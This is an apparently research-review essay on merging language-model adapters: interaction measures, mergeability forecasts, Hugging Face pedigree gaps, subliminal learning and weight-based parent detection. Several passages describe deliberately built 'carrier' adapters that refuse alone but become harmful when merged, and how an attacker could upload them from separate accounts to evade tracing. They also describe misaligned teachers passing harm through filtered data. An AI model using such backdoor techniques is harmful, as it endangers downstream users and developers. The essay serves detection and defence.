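Geneticists speak of epistasis when the effect of one gene variant depends on which other variants accompany it. The counterpart in merging is the interaction that Ji and colleagues define, the part of a merge's effect that the parents' separate effects don't explain. A tester can calculate it from four scores on the same test:

interaction = merge − first parent − second parent + base model

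The base model's score is added back at the end because subtracting both parents' scores removes it twice. Each parent's change must have the same strength alone as in the merge.

Suppose a base model answers 1% of harmful requests and each of two parents answers 10%. Each parent's change adds 9 points, so a merge that adds both changes in full would answer 19% if they did not interact. If the merge answers 55%, the interaction is 55 − 10 − 10 + 1 = 36 points. If the merge answers 5%, the interaction is −14 points, and the two changes partly cancel each other's harm.

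The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Adding percentages can give impossible forecasts, such as 119% for two parents at 60%. Statisticians often use odds instead. In the first example, the base model's odds of answering are 1 to 99 and each parent's are 1 to 9, which is 11 times higher. If both changes together multiply the odds by 11 × 11 = 121, the merge's odds are 121 to 99, or 55%. This merge has an interaction of 36 points in percentages but none in odds. A researcher working in odds could therefore report that the changes combined as expected, even though two models that rarely answer harmful requests had produced one that answers them more than half the time.

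### Why the result depends on the prompts

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, used a scale of this second kind. They trained adapters for mathematics, programming, general instructions and safety, mostly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. They then merged the adapters in pairs and examined the probabilities each merged model gave for the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer.

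A language model calculates a raw score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues added the raw scores from the two adapters used separately, subtracted the base model's scores, and converted the result into the probabilities they would expect if the adapters did not interact. They measured the gap between these and the merged model's actual probabilities, then divided the average gap by the average distance between the merged model and the base model. A ratio of 8% means that the part not explained by the adapters' separate effects is 8% as large as the merged model's total difference from the base model.

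They repeated this for 49 combinations of mixing weights, varying each adapter's weight from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. In 13 of these, at least one weight is zero, and these measure the base model and each adapter on its own. The reported ratio is an average over the other 36, so it could hide a strong interaction in one corner of the grid.

The main comparison was between two pairs that shared the same programming adapter. Zhu and colleagues first scaled all the adapters to the same size, so that a larger change could not explain the difference:

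| Prompts about | Programming + mathematics | Programming + safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Programming | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% |

A tester who used only mathematics prompts would have concluded that the two pairs behave alike. The differences on programming and general prompts also appeared in a smaller and a larger Qwen model, in a Llama model, and in models fine-tuned without adapters.

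The format of a prompt mattered as much as its subject. On 60 public programming prompts, the two pairs differed by 6.9 points. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction template they had used to train the adapters, the difference fell to 0.3 points. They predicted that another chat template, which they had not used in training, would have the same effect, but the difference rose to 12.5 points.

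Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, found that the ratio fell because its denominator grew. With the familiar template, the models moved about 13 times further from the base model, while the interaction itself did not shrink. When Zhu merged six adapters instead of two, the template no longer hid the interaction, and the ratio rose from 0.003 to 0.82. People usually test merged models in the format used for training, so they could easily miss an interaction that appears when a user writes a plain prompt.

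### Eight predictions about unseen pairs

Calculating an interaction requires making the merge, so the calculation isn't a forecast. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested whether results from known pairs could help predict those from new ones. Before training two more adapters, for summarising and translation, they predicted that each would interact strongly with the safety and general-instruction adapters and weakly with the mathematics adapter. This gave four "high" pairs and two "low" pairs, or eight comparisons between a high pair and a low one.

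All eight came out as predicted. Averaged over six kinds of prompt, the high pairs had ratios of 9.4% to 16.6% and the low pairs had 6.1% and 8.5%. But the pairs share adapters, so this is much weaker evidence than eight independent successes. The four original tasks could be assigned to the predicted categories in only 12 ways, and a random assignment would have done as well 1 time in 12 (p = 0.083).

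The predictions were also much more accurate on some prompts than others. They were right in every comparison on general, safety and summarising prompts, but in only half on programming prompts and three of eight on mathematics prompts. Pairs that included the programming adapter should have ranked in the middle, but they ranked below the high pairs in only five of eight comparisons.

The forecast relied on what the adapters were for. Statistics computed from the weights or from the similarity of the training data did not predict how unseen pairs would interact. A tester with accurate descriptions of two adapters may therefore be able to guess roughly how they will interact without opening the files.

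Zhu and colleagues also merged two adapters trained for the same task from different random seeds. On programming prompts the ratio was 9.3%, higher than for programming and safety, although they had expected almost no interaction. Adding both adapters in full roughly doubles one change, but the effect of that change need not double. The closest counterpart of a recessive defect would arise this way, so merges of near relatives may not be safe when the user adds their changes instead of averaging them.

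A large interaction still doesn't mean a merge is bad. Zhu took merged models that had lost most of their programming ability and subtracted the interaction from their internal activity as they ran. This left the smaller model's programming score unchanged and recovered at most 4% of the loss in a model with 7 billion weights. Zhu concludes that the parents' separate changes caused the damage. On pairs left out of the calibration, the size of the internal interaction had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the interaction in the output (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), which Zhu considers good enough only for coarse screening.

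### One model or a pair

Checking each model once would be enough if some models merged badly with every partner. *Will it Merge?* (2026) supports this idea, reporting that some fine-tuned changes survive merging well whichever models are combined, and that the best predictor of this is how much knowledge of the subject the base model already had. Plant breeders make a similar assumption when they rate a line's general combining ability. If harmful knowledge behaves in the same way, the kinds already partly present in a base model would be the most likely to survive a merge.

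Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that the partner and the merging method matter too. They fine-tuned an image model for 20 tasks, calculated 28 measures for each of the 190 possible pairs, and then merged every pair by five methods. A weighted sum of the measures predicted how much accuracy a merge would keep, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 for pairs that included a task left out when the weights were fitted. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that the prediction explained, which was between a fifth and a half.

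The most useful measures compared the parents' gradients, which show in which direction and by how much to change each weight to reduce the error on some examples. Removing these measures lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, while removing the angles and distances between task vectors lowered it by only about 0.01. The best combination of measures also differed between merging methods, with plain averaging and DARE in one group and TIES and task-vector addition in another. A pair that looks compatible for averaging may therefore merge badly with TIES.

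These positions conflict less over hidden harm than over lost skills. A wheat variety has the Ne1 gene whether or not anyone crosses it, so being a carrier is a property of one parent, although whether the offspring die depends on both parents.

### Asking the parents questions

Gilestro compared measurements on weights with a simpler method, which is to ask both parents the same questions and count how often their answers differ. The test used 39 pairs of adapters, covering 13 kinds of pair trained three times each. In some pairs, the two adapters learned contradictory ways of answering the same questions. In others, they learned the same way of answering the same questions. A third group trained on unrelated tasks for increasing lengths of time. This let Gilestro separate the effects of conflict, shared training data and long training.

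Before merging, Gilestro took six measurements:

| Measurement | How it is obtained |
|---|---|
| Share of questions that the parents answer differently | Asking questions |
| Share they answer differently while both are confident | Asking questions |
| Each parent's accuracy on the other's task | Asking questions |
| Angle between the parents' changes | Comparing weights |
| Distance between the parents' changes | Comparing weights |
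| Agreement between the two tasks' gradients | Calculating gradients at the base model |

The loss from each merge was the gap between its accuracy and the accuracy the pair would have reached if the right specialist had answered every question. The parents' rate of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with this loss, and counting only confident disagreements barely changed it, to 0.46. The angle and distance between the parents' changes showed no detectable relation to the loss. The gradients were more closely related to it than angle and distance were, but less closely than disagreement was.

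The result for angles shows how easily such a test can mislead. In an earlier version, the angle was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60, but this fell to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that shared data but did not conflict. Before that, all the pairs trained on the same questions had been taught to answer them differently. Shared questions make two changes point in similar directions, so the angle had reflected shared training data rather than conflict itself. Gilestro knows of no earlier study that controlled for this, and the same problem could affect other reported predictors, including those of Zhou and colleagues.

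With only 39 pairs, many closely related, the differences between individual predictors were not statistically significant. Gilestro had also deliberately built contradictions into some of the pairs, which favours a measure of disagreement. Still, the finding about weights is consistent with *PermDoRA* (2026), which reports that merging methods that account for adapter geometry did not substantially reduce interference in the cases it tested.

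### Forecasting during training

*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes MergeProbe, a system designed to give a warning even earlier, after a new adapter has completed 10% of its training. It combines about 200 numbers per adapter, covering the direction of its weight changes, its gradients, how much it disturbs the model's internal activity on another adapter's task, and simple facts such as the size of its training set. From these it predicts how much of each adapter's gain over the base model will remain after merging. It then recommends merging the adapters, changing their mixing weights, removing the parts that conflict, or keeping some adapters separate.

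On five adapters, including one for safety, Tang and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Average gain kept | Safety gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.5% | 58.3% |
| TIES | 77.0% | 67.5% |
| MergeProbe | 91.4% | 88.7% |

According to an appendix, these figures come from a simulator and small pilot runs and are meant to show the expected order of the methods, so they are not evidence that MergeProbe works on real adapters. The simulator produces early signals that become more informative as training goes on. This builds in much of what a real test would have to establish. MergeProbe also kept an average of 2.4 adapters separate, and its average result fell to 80.3% when Tang and colleagues forced it to merge everything.

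Tang and colleagues' treatment of safety is more useful than their scores. They judge a merge by its worst result as well as its average, because a model that is good at mathematics but has stopped refusing harmful requests is unacceptable. They suggest that refusal depends on a narrow set of directions in the weights, which training for another skill can overwrite as a side effect. In their simulated results, other adapters damaged safety adapters more often than the reverse. They describe a safety adapter and a mathematics adapter that change the weights in almost perpendicular directions, yet the merged model loses refusals. Choudhary and colleagues found a similar loss in real models, where one of two safety skills largely disappeared after merging even though their task vectors were almost perpendicular.

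Tang and colleagues also warn that three adapters can conflict even if every pair looks safe, so MergeProbe has a separate part that assesses the whole set. Removing that part lowered the simulated average from 91.4% to 87.2%. The size of that drop means little, but the warning fits the earlier example of harm that needs three changes at once.

### Faulty adapters that look like interference

A merge may also perform badly simply because one of its adapters is faulty. In their audit, Aharon and colleagues removed about 12 points of apparent interference on school mathematics by replacing two of the four adapters in a merge. One was almost empty, with a total change at least 50 times smaller than that of any sound adapter in the set, and adding it to the four sound ones lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Nearly all of the apparent interference came from the other, which had the wrong base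 model. Adding it cut the merge's score from 61.5% to 38.1%.

This adapter was easy to identify from its records because its configuration file named Llama 3, although its public page offered it for Llama 3.1. But when Aharon and colleagues compared the model's output with and without the adapter on ten short prompts, the difference was within the range seen with the sound adapters. A few test prompts therefore can't replace checking the declared base.

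Few of the 80 randomly sampled adapters passed the audit. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base from the one the researchers had searched for, and many of these would work well on the base they named. None of the 40 adapters found in a search for Mistral 7B passed, mostly because their makers had trained them for earlier versions than the one tested.

The interaction formula gives a further check on the four sound adapters. Used alone, the programming adapter changed the mathematics score by −2.2 points, the mathematics adapter by −4.7, the general language adapter by −5.3 and the medical adapter by +1.6, a total of −10.6. The merge lost 10.5 points in one run and 9.2 in another, so there is no sign of an interaction, although the scores are too noisy to rule out one of a few points. Testing each adapter separately on mathematics could therefore have predicted roughly how much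 the merge would lose.

### Lost ability and concealed danger

None of these forecasting studies tested whether measuring two safe parent models can reveal that their merge would be harmful. Zhu and colleagues say they did not measure harmful answers or excessive refusals, and Gilestro and Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy.

Asking the parents questions would catch some dangerous pairs. If one parent refuses a harmful request and the other answers it, the tester has a reason to look closer. The method might also expose a pair in which one parent refuses and the other tries to help but gives a useless answer. Both parents would have low harmful-response rates, so the tester would have to compare their answers rather than the rates.

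Counting how often two models disagree about whether to comply, however, misses carriers that both refuse. The adapters in *Colluding LoRA* refused when tested alone, so this count would have rated them a perfectly safe pair. (Some of Li and colleagues' altered parents would have been easier to catch, because they had become visibly more harmful.) Statistics computed from the weights have also failed to single out parents that researchers deliberately made harmful when merged.

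A forecasting program is also limited because it learns from past merges with known outcomes. Researchers can produce as many examples of lost ability as they like, but there is no documented case of safe parents accidentally producing a harmful model. A program trained on deliberate attacks might learn only to recognise the attackers' methods.

Even an imprecise forecast could help testers decide which pairs to test first. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 pairs are dangerous, and that a forecast flags 90% of the dangerous pairs and 10% of the others. It would flag 10,080 pairs, of which 90 are dangerous. Rejecting all the flagged pairs would discard 9,990 safe ones, but testing them first could find most of the dangerous pairs with about a tenth of the tests needed to check every pair. Nobody has measured such rates for hidden harm, and an attacker who knew how the forecast worked could design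 a pair to avoid being flagged.

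## What the family records of public models show

Finding the models descended from a known carrier depends on what their uploaders recorded. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards*, an uploader can name a model's parent in a field of its model card, the file that describes the model, and can list two or more parents for a merge. The site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Users can search for all the models that name a particular parent.

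For a merge, this field lists the parents' names but not their mixing weights, although some uploaders publish their merging settings separately. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring how closely language models are related, reports that the collection held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026.

### Wide families with few merges

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models and drew their family trees. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members in five generations. The IBM model has 18 children: 5 fine-tuned models and 13 quantized copies. The other 128 members all descend from two of the fine-tuned children. A harmful trait in the IBM model could reach all 146 descendants, while one that first arose in a quantized copy would stop there, as far as the records show.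 A platform with time to check only two of the children should therefore choose the two with recorded offspring.

Some families are much larger, and a few lines reach nearly 40 generations if one follows only the first-named parent of each merge. But most fine-tuning families are wide rather than deep. Laufer and colleagues counted about 120 million pairs of siblings, compared with 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 chains of four. (A single parent with 500 children accounts for 124,750 of the sibling pairs.)

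The Granite tree contains no merges, which Laufer and colleagues found to be much rarer than other kinds of derived model. In February 2026, Wei, Kang and colleagues found 685,139 models with usable family records, of which 14,455, or about 2%, were merges (*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, 2026). Crisostomi's figure of 30% was for a public ranking of language models, where people compete for high scores. Horwitz and colleagues found that merging is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models.

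The 2% is a rough figure. One of the merges that Wei and colleagues describe, Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, has an image-processing model and a Qwen language model among its parents. Their architectures differ, so Nvidia could not have averaged their weights and presumably joined them as separate components. But many real merges have no recorded parents and are missing from the count.

Even a small number of merges can connect many families. The largest connected group in Wei and colleagues' data has 299,490 models, 43.7% of the total, and Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all models could end up in one group if merging becomes more popular. But most models in such a group could not have inherited a given trait, because traits pass only from parent to child. In the data, 29,286 models, about 4%, have both a recorded parent and recorded offspring. Only models like these can pass on a trait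 they inherited, so they are good candidates for early testing.

### Which traits persist

Laufer and colleagues compared related models by the labels on their pages, such as licence, language and task. Models in the same family had more similar labels than models picked at random. But models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, which would be surprising if labels changed at random. People who fine-tune the same model tend to change it in the same ways. For example, a base model may list many languages while most of its fine-tuned versions list only English.

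The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of cases, and the task differed in 23%. When licences changed, they mostly became more permissive, sometimes against the parent's terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement, yet the licence that replaced it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions on use. A parent's model card was also about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If uploaders drop licence terms they must pass on, a voluntary safety warning on a parent's card is unlikely to survive for several generations.

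These labels describe what uploaders wrote about their models, not how the models behave. Separate evidence suggests that related models tend to have similar abilities. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which test questions each of up to 2,934 public models would answer correctly. Adding family relationships to the prediction method raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points, and the method also worked for new merges with few or no test results. However, both these predictions and the estimates that Horwitz and colleagues made from relatives' scores would miss a complementary defect, because the relatives look sound.

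### How much is missing

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, by Horwitz and colleagues, reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a documented parent, so more than 70% do not. It also reports that over 60% have no documentation of any kind. In July 2026, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) mistakenly cited the 60% figure as the share of models with no documented parent.

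A larger count supports the higher figure. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about parentage for only 25.8%. Popular models had better records, but 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth lacked this information, compared with more than 88% of models below the 40th percentile for downloads. Base models have no parent to name, but they account for few of these gaps, because Lan and colleagues estimate that 99.6% of all models derive from another one.

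The gaps add up over generations, because a search for descendants stops at the first missing link. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has the same chance of being on record, independently of the others:

| Chance that one link is on record | Children found | Grandchildren found | Great-grandchildren found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.8% (all models) | 25.8% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 45.7% (most downloaded fifth) | 45.7% | 20.9% | 9.5% |

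Gaps in real family records are not independent, since a careful uploader may document a whole series of models. Even so, the distant descendants of a model that carries a hidden trait will usually be the hardest to find.

A model's public record may name its parent without including what the uploader did to that parent. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found that this information was missing for more than half of 317,133 language models. They trained a program to guess it from each model's configuration file and tags. Including the guesses raised the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788, and many merges that had seemed to stand alone turned out to be steps in longer chains. Some of the guesses will be wrong, but merges of merges are probably more common than the records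 show.

### Calculating an ancestor's share

If the pedigree is complete and includes the mixing weights, anyone can calculate how much of an early ancestor is left in a merge made by repeated averaging. They multiply the mixing weights along each path from the ancestor to the merge, then add the products.

Suppose M1 is half A and half B, and M2 is half M1 and half A. The direct path from A to M2 contributes 0.5 and the path through M1 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so A's share of M2 is 0.75. B's only path is through M1, so its share is 0.25.

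The weights from the first merging example confirm this. If a weight is 1.4 in A and 0.8 in B, it is 1.1 in M1 and 1.25 in M2, which equals 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.8. Cattle breeders halve at each generation in the same way, but their result is a probability rather than an exact share.

The shares are useful because they show which descendants contain both halves of a complementary defect, and in what proportions. In the table, A and B are the two carriers from the 4ab example, and C is a clean model:

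| Merge | Made from equal parts of | A's share | B's share | Harm (4ab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| M2 | M1 and A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| M3 | M2 and C | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| M4 | M3 and B | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

By M3, the harm has fallen so far that a safety test might miss it, but merging M3 with B to make M4 more than doubles it. B is harmless alone, so the maker of M4 could have tested both parents and found little wrong. The family record would have shown that M3 already contained A.

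The same sum works when a user adds full task vectors instead of averaging. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the base model then counts as another parent, with a mixing weight of 1 minus the total of the others. If A and B are both added in full, their shares are 1 each and the base's is −1. For TIES and DARE the shares are only approximate, because these methods drop individual changes. Fine-tuning after a merge adds changes that came from no ancestor. Khan and colleagues also found that an ancestor's share of the weights is not the same as its share of the behaviour.

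### Using a pedigree once a carrier is known

If the harm comes from one parent alone, the platform can list that model's descendants, warn their users and test them in order of the parent's share. A complementary defect requires two lists. Suppose A has 200 descendants and B has 150, and 10 models are on both lists. Those 10 already contain both halves of the defect and need testing first. The other 190 descendants of A and 140 of B may be safe to use, but nobody should merge a model from one group with a model from the other. There are 26,600 such pairs, and labelling the 330 models would be enough to warn about all of them.

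Each label should name the model that is dangerous to merge with, much as cattle registries name the defect an animal carries. Merging software could also read the labels and warn a user who selects a dangerous pair.

Nguyen and colleagues studied flagged models and showed how far one can spread. Their main example, a small model that classifies the sentiment of a text, has been downloaded more than 655,000 times. They found it in 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face and in 449 code repositories on GitHub, and its 24 child models had been downloaded 11,925 times. The fault is in the model's file, not its answers, but a model with harmful behaviour could spread by the same routes.

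A pedigree would have listed the model's 24 children but not the applications that use it, so Nguyen and colleagues had to search program code for the model's name. They found 657 of the flagged models in use, in a total of 1,239 applications. They consider these counts a lower limit because much reuse leaves no trace in public code. None of the common coding patterns they identified included a check on where a model came from.

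Withdrawing the original would not remove all these copies. Five of the 449 repositories distribute ready-to-run software with the model already inside. Hugging Face lets an uploader link an old model's page to the newer version that replaces it, but someone who uses a merge made from the old model may never visit that page. Nguyen and colleagues propose warnings in a standard format that software could pass on automatically to a model's descendants and the applications that use them. This would work only where the links between models and their descendants are recorded, so a platform that withdraws a carrier should keep its entry in the family tree.

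### False records and hidden partners

Hugging Face doesn't verify the parent models that uploaders name. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy these details from other models' pages or edit them so that they no longer show the model's true descent. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a more serious case, Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied it, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Such disputes partly prompted Bin Adil and Aamir to build their program, which checks claims of parentage against samples of a model's weights.

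An attacker with two complementary carriers could upload them from separate accounts and truthfully list the same popular base model as the parent of both. The carriers would look like any two of that model's many children, because the parent field doesn't show who is behind a model. Someone who later identified one carrier could use the family records to trace its descendants, but not to find its partner.

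### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model without receiving any of its weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, often to make a cheaper version of the teacher. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about an April paper in *Nature*, describes how Alex Cloud and colleagues tested what other traits the student picks up. They prompted GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to have a favourite animal or tree and had it generate data made up only of numbers. They then trained a student on those numbers.

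When asked, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The researchers call this subliminal learning. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher also produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. In Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves towards the teacher's weights, under suitable conditions, when it learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject.

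A shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They varied what the two models had in common and counted the runs in which a student favoured the animal more than any student in a control group did:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
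|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million weights, and the last is for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. Some runs had large effects that the medians don't show. In one run where the models shared neither starting weights nor data order, the preference rose by 61 points.

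*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026) reports a different result for larger models. It describes tests between an OLMo and a Qwen model in both directions, using preferences for cats, dogs and tigers, and no preference passed from one model to the other. Both findings can be right, because Tang, Anand and Paulo tried many training settings and looked for occasional successes.

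Filtering the data for meaning may not help much. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This destroyed any pattern in their order, but 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models.

Traits pass most easily through training data between models that share a base, and these are also the models that people can merge. A developer could train a new model on a carrier's outputs and name only the base model as its parent. The record would be accurate but would leave out the carrier. The researchers in these studies did not test whether half of a complementary defect can pass on in this way, and most of the traits they tested were simple preferences. A pedigree would have to record which model generated each set of training data to trace this route. Hugging Face has a field for the datasets used in training, but the uploader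 would have to fill it in, and the dataset's page would have to name the model that produced the data.

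## Recovering a model's parents from its weights

When the record of a model's parents is missing or false, its weights are still evidence of where it came from, because fine-tuning leaves them close to those of the base model. Anyone who can read the files can compare the two sets of weights without the uploader's help.

modelDNA, a program that Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, does so without downloading whole models. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes. The program reads 100 to 300 megabytes of it, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection and needs no graphics processor.

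### Comparing samples of weights

A model stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices, several to a layer. modelDNA samples about half a million weights from each matrix, in 32 blocks of 16,384 neighbouring weights. It calculates the positions of the blocks from the matrix's role, layer and size, not its contents, so it samples two models of the same shape in exactly the same places and can compare them weight by weight. On this comparison, where 1 is a perfect match, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

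The program also makes three less direct comparisons. It checks how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer and compares some short lists of weights that rescale or shift the signal inside the network. It also compares singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions and stay the same if the neurons are reordered.

A statistical formula then combines the four results into a probability that one model derives from the other. The program reports a match at 0.90 or above and an inconclusive result between 0.50 and 0.90. It also shows typical scores for unrelated models, because a similarity score means little without a comparison. In the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, people argued for days about a correlation of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, 0.3 to 0.7.

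Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on 15 public models whose makers had documented the parent, with 8 base models as candidates. They left two out of the scoring in advance because they expected the program to give no clear answer. One was SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers where its parent has 32, and the other was a copy in a compressed format that the program can't fully read. The program ranked the true parent first for all 13 remaining models. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest among the 107 wrong pairings was 0.66.

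This is a good result, but the test was small. Even if the program wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, a test of 107 independent pairs would have a 34% chance of showing no false matches. At that 1% rate, comparing an unrelated model with all 37 base models in the program's database would produce at least one false match 31% of the time.

### Solving for the mixture

Finding a merge's parents takes a further step. Merging software applies the same arithmetic at every position, so the sampled weights of a merge are the same mixture of its parents' samples as the whole model is of the whole parents. A small case shows how to work backwards from this. Suppose that three sampled weights are (2, 0, 4) in one parent, (0, 2, 2) in the other and (1, 1, 3) in the merge. If the first parent's share is s, the second parent's is 1 − s:

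| Position | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2s + 0(1 − s) = 1 | s = ½ |
| 2 | 0s + 2(1 − s) = 1 | s = ½ |
| 3 | 4s + 2(1 − s) = 3 | s = ½ |

All three positions give equal shares. If the merge's third weight were 5, that position would give s = 1.5. No single mixture would then fit all three positions, which would suggest a missing parent, later training or a merging method that isn't a plain weighted sum.

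With real models, the positions never agree perfectly, so the program looks for the shares that leave the smallest total squared error. For two parents, the formula is

s = (merge − second parent) · (first parent − second parent) / |first parent − second parent|²

where the dot means multiplying the values at each position and adding the results. In the example, this is (1, −1, 1) · (2, −2, 2) / 12 = 6/12 = ½.

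The calculation works only because the shares must add up to 1. Two models fine-tuned from the same base are almost identical, so without this rule the program could shift much of one model's share to the other with hardly any effect on the fit. The rule lets the program subtract what the models have in common and work with their differences. If the base model is one of the candidates, these differences are the task vectors, which usually point in different directions and are much easier to tell apart.

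Adding a second candidate parent nearly always improves the fit a little, even for a model that is not a merge. The program therefore measures how much allowing a mixture reduces the error left by the best single parent. Bin Adil and Aamir found that the error falls by nearly 100% for an exact merge, about 40% for a merge that was fine-tuned afterwards, and about 25% for an ordinary fine-tuned model with an irrelevant second candidate. The program classifies a model as a merge only if the reduction is at least 30%.

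### Tests on published merges

Monarch-7B is a merge of three models, made with DARE and TIES, and its maker published mixing weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The program recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published weights. But it labelled the result ambiguous, because allowing a mixture removed only 22% of the error. Two of the parents had nearly identical task vectors, and DARE's random deletions had added noise about as large as the task vectors themselves.

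The maker of another merge, NeuralPipe-7B, used different mixing weights in different layers. The program identified the model as a merge and recovered the mixing weights for each layer. Its largest error in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, was 0.048.

The third case, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch-7B alone. When Monarch-7B was among the candidates, the program assigned it a share of 1.000. When the candidates included only more distant ancestors, the program assigned one of them a share of 0.44. It did not classify AlphaMonarch-7B as a merge, but reading the 0.44 as part of a merge recipe would have been a mistake.

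The main practical difficulty is choosing the candidate parents. Without a list of candidates, the program reports a likely merge only if the model it scans matches base models from two families. Most merges combine models from the same family, so a scan would identify the family but miss the merge. A platform could avoid this by sampling every known descendant of a popular base model in advance. Sampling 1,000 models at two minutes each would take 33 hours, and storing the samples would take about 1.5 gigabytes. The published tests used only a few candidates, so it is unknown whether the calculation stays accurate with 1,000, many of them nearly alike.

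*Stemma*, a separate research prototype, also calculates mixtures from samples. In four test merges, it reported no false parents but found only 79% of the true ones on average. It found 58% in the two TIES merges, probably because TIES discards so many of each parent's changes. A warning system that relied on it would miss some descendants of a harmful model.

### Whether two models share an ancestor

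Comparing two models' weights position by position fails if somebody has shuffled one model's neurons, which can be done without changing its output. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, August 2026) describes a test that shuffling doesn't affect. The test requires the full weights of both models, which must have the same number of layers and the same width.

The test multiplies the weight matrix leading into a block of neurons by the one leading out of it. Each entry of the product is a sum over all the neurons, so reordering the neurons doesn't change it. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the product unchanged.

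Training pushes the values on the matrix's diagonal in the same direction in all networks of the usual design, so part of this product looks similar even in unrelated models. The test removes this part by subtracting the diagonal's average from each diagonal value. If the diagonal holds −3 and −1, the average is −2, and the centred values are −1 and 1. What remains is the block's "centred residual signature". The final score is the average similarity of the two models' signatures, which is near 1 for close relatives and near 0 for unrelated models.

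| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Vicuna, a fine-tuned model | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama, which had much more further training | 0.336 |
| Seven separately trained models of the same shape | 0.0004 or less |

Thakur and Khoury also shuffled neurons in fine-tuned versions of four public base models. This did not change the score, while a direct comparison of weights lost more than 93% of its signal. Related models score far higher than unrelated ones, but the formal evidence is weaker than that gap suggests. The test classifies two models as related if their score is higher than that of every unrelated model tried, so with seven unrelated models the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 8.

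The score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the ancestor. It is also of little use for finding the parents of an ordinary merge. All models fine-tuned from Llama 2 share an ancestor, so thousands of models that had no part in the merge would score high along with the true parents. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) offer some help in telling close relatives apart. They compared the main directions of the weight matrices in more than 110 pairs of models and could detect differences in the amount of data and the type of training that followed a shared base.

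### Which model came first

People who want to warn the users of a harmful model's descendants need to know which of two related models descends from the other. In September 2026, Li, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Witness Overlap* how to determine this using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. The test requires the weights of all three models.

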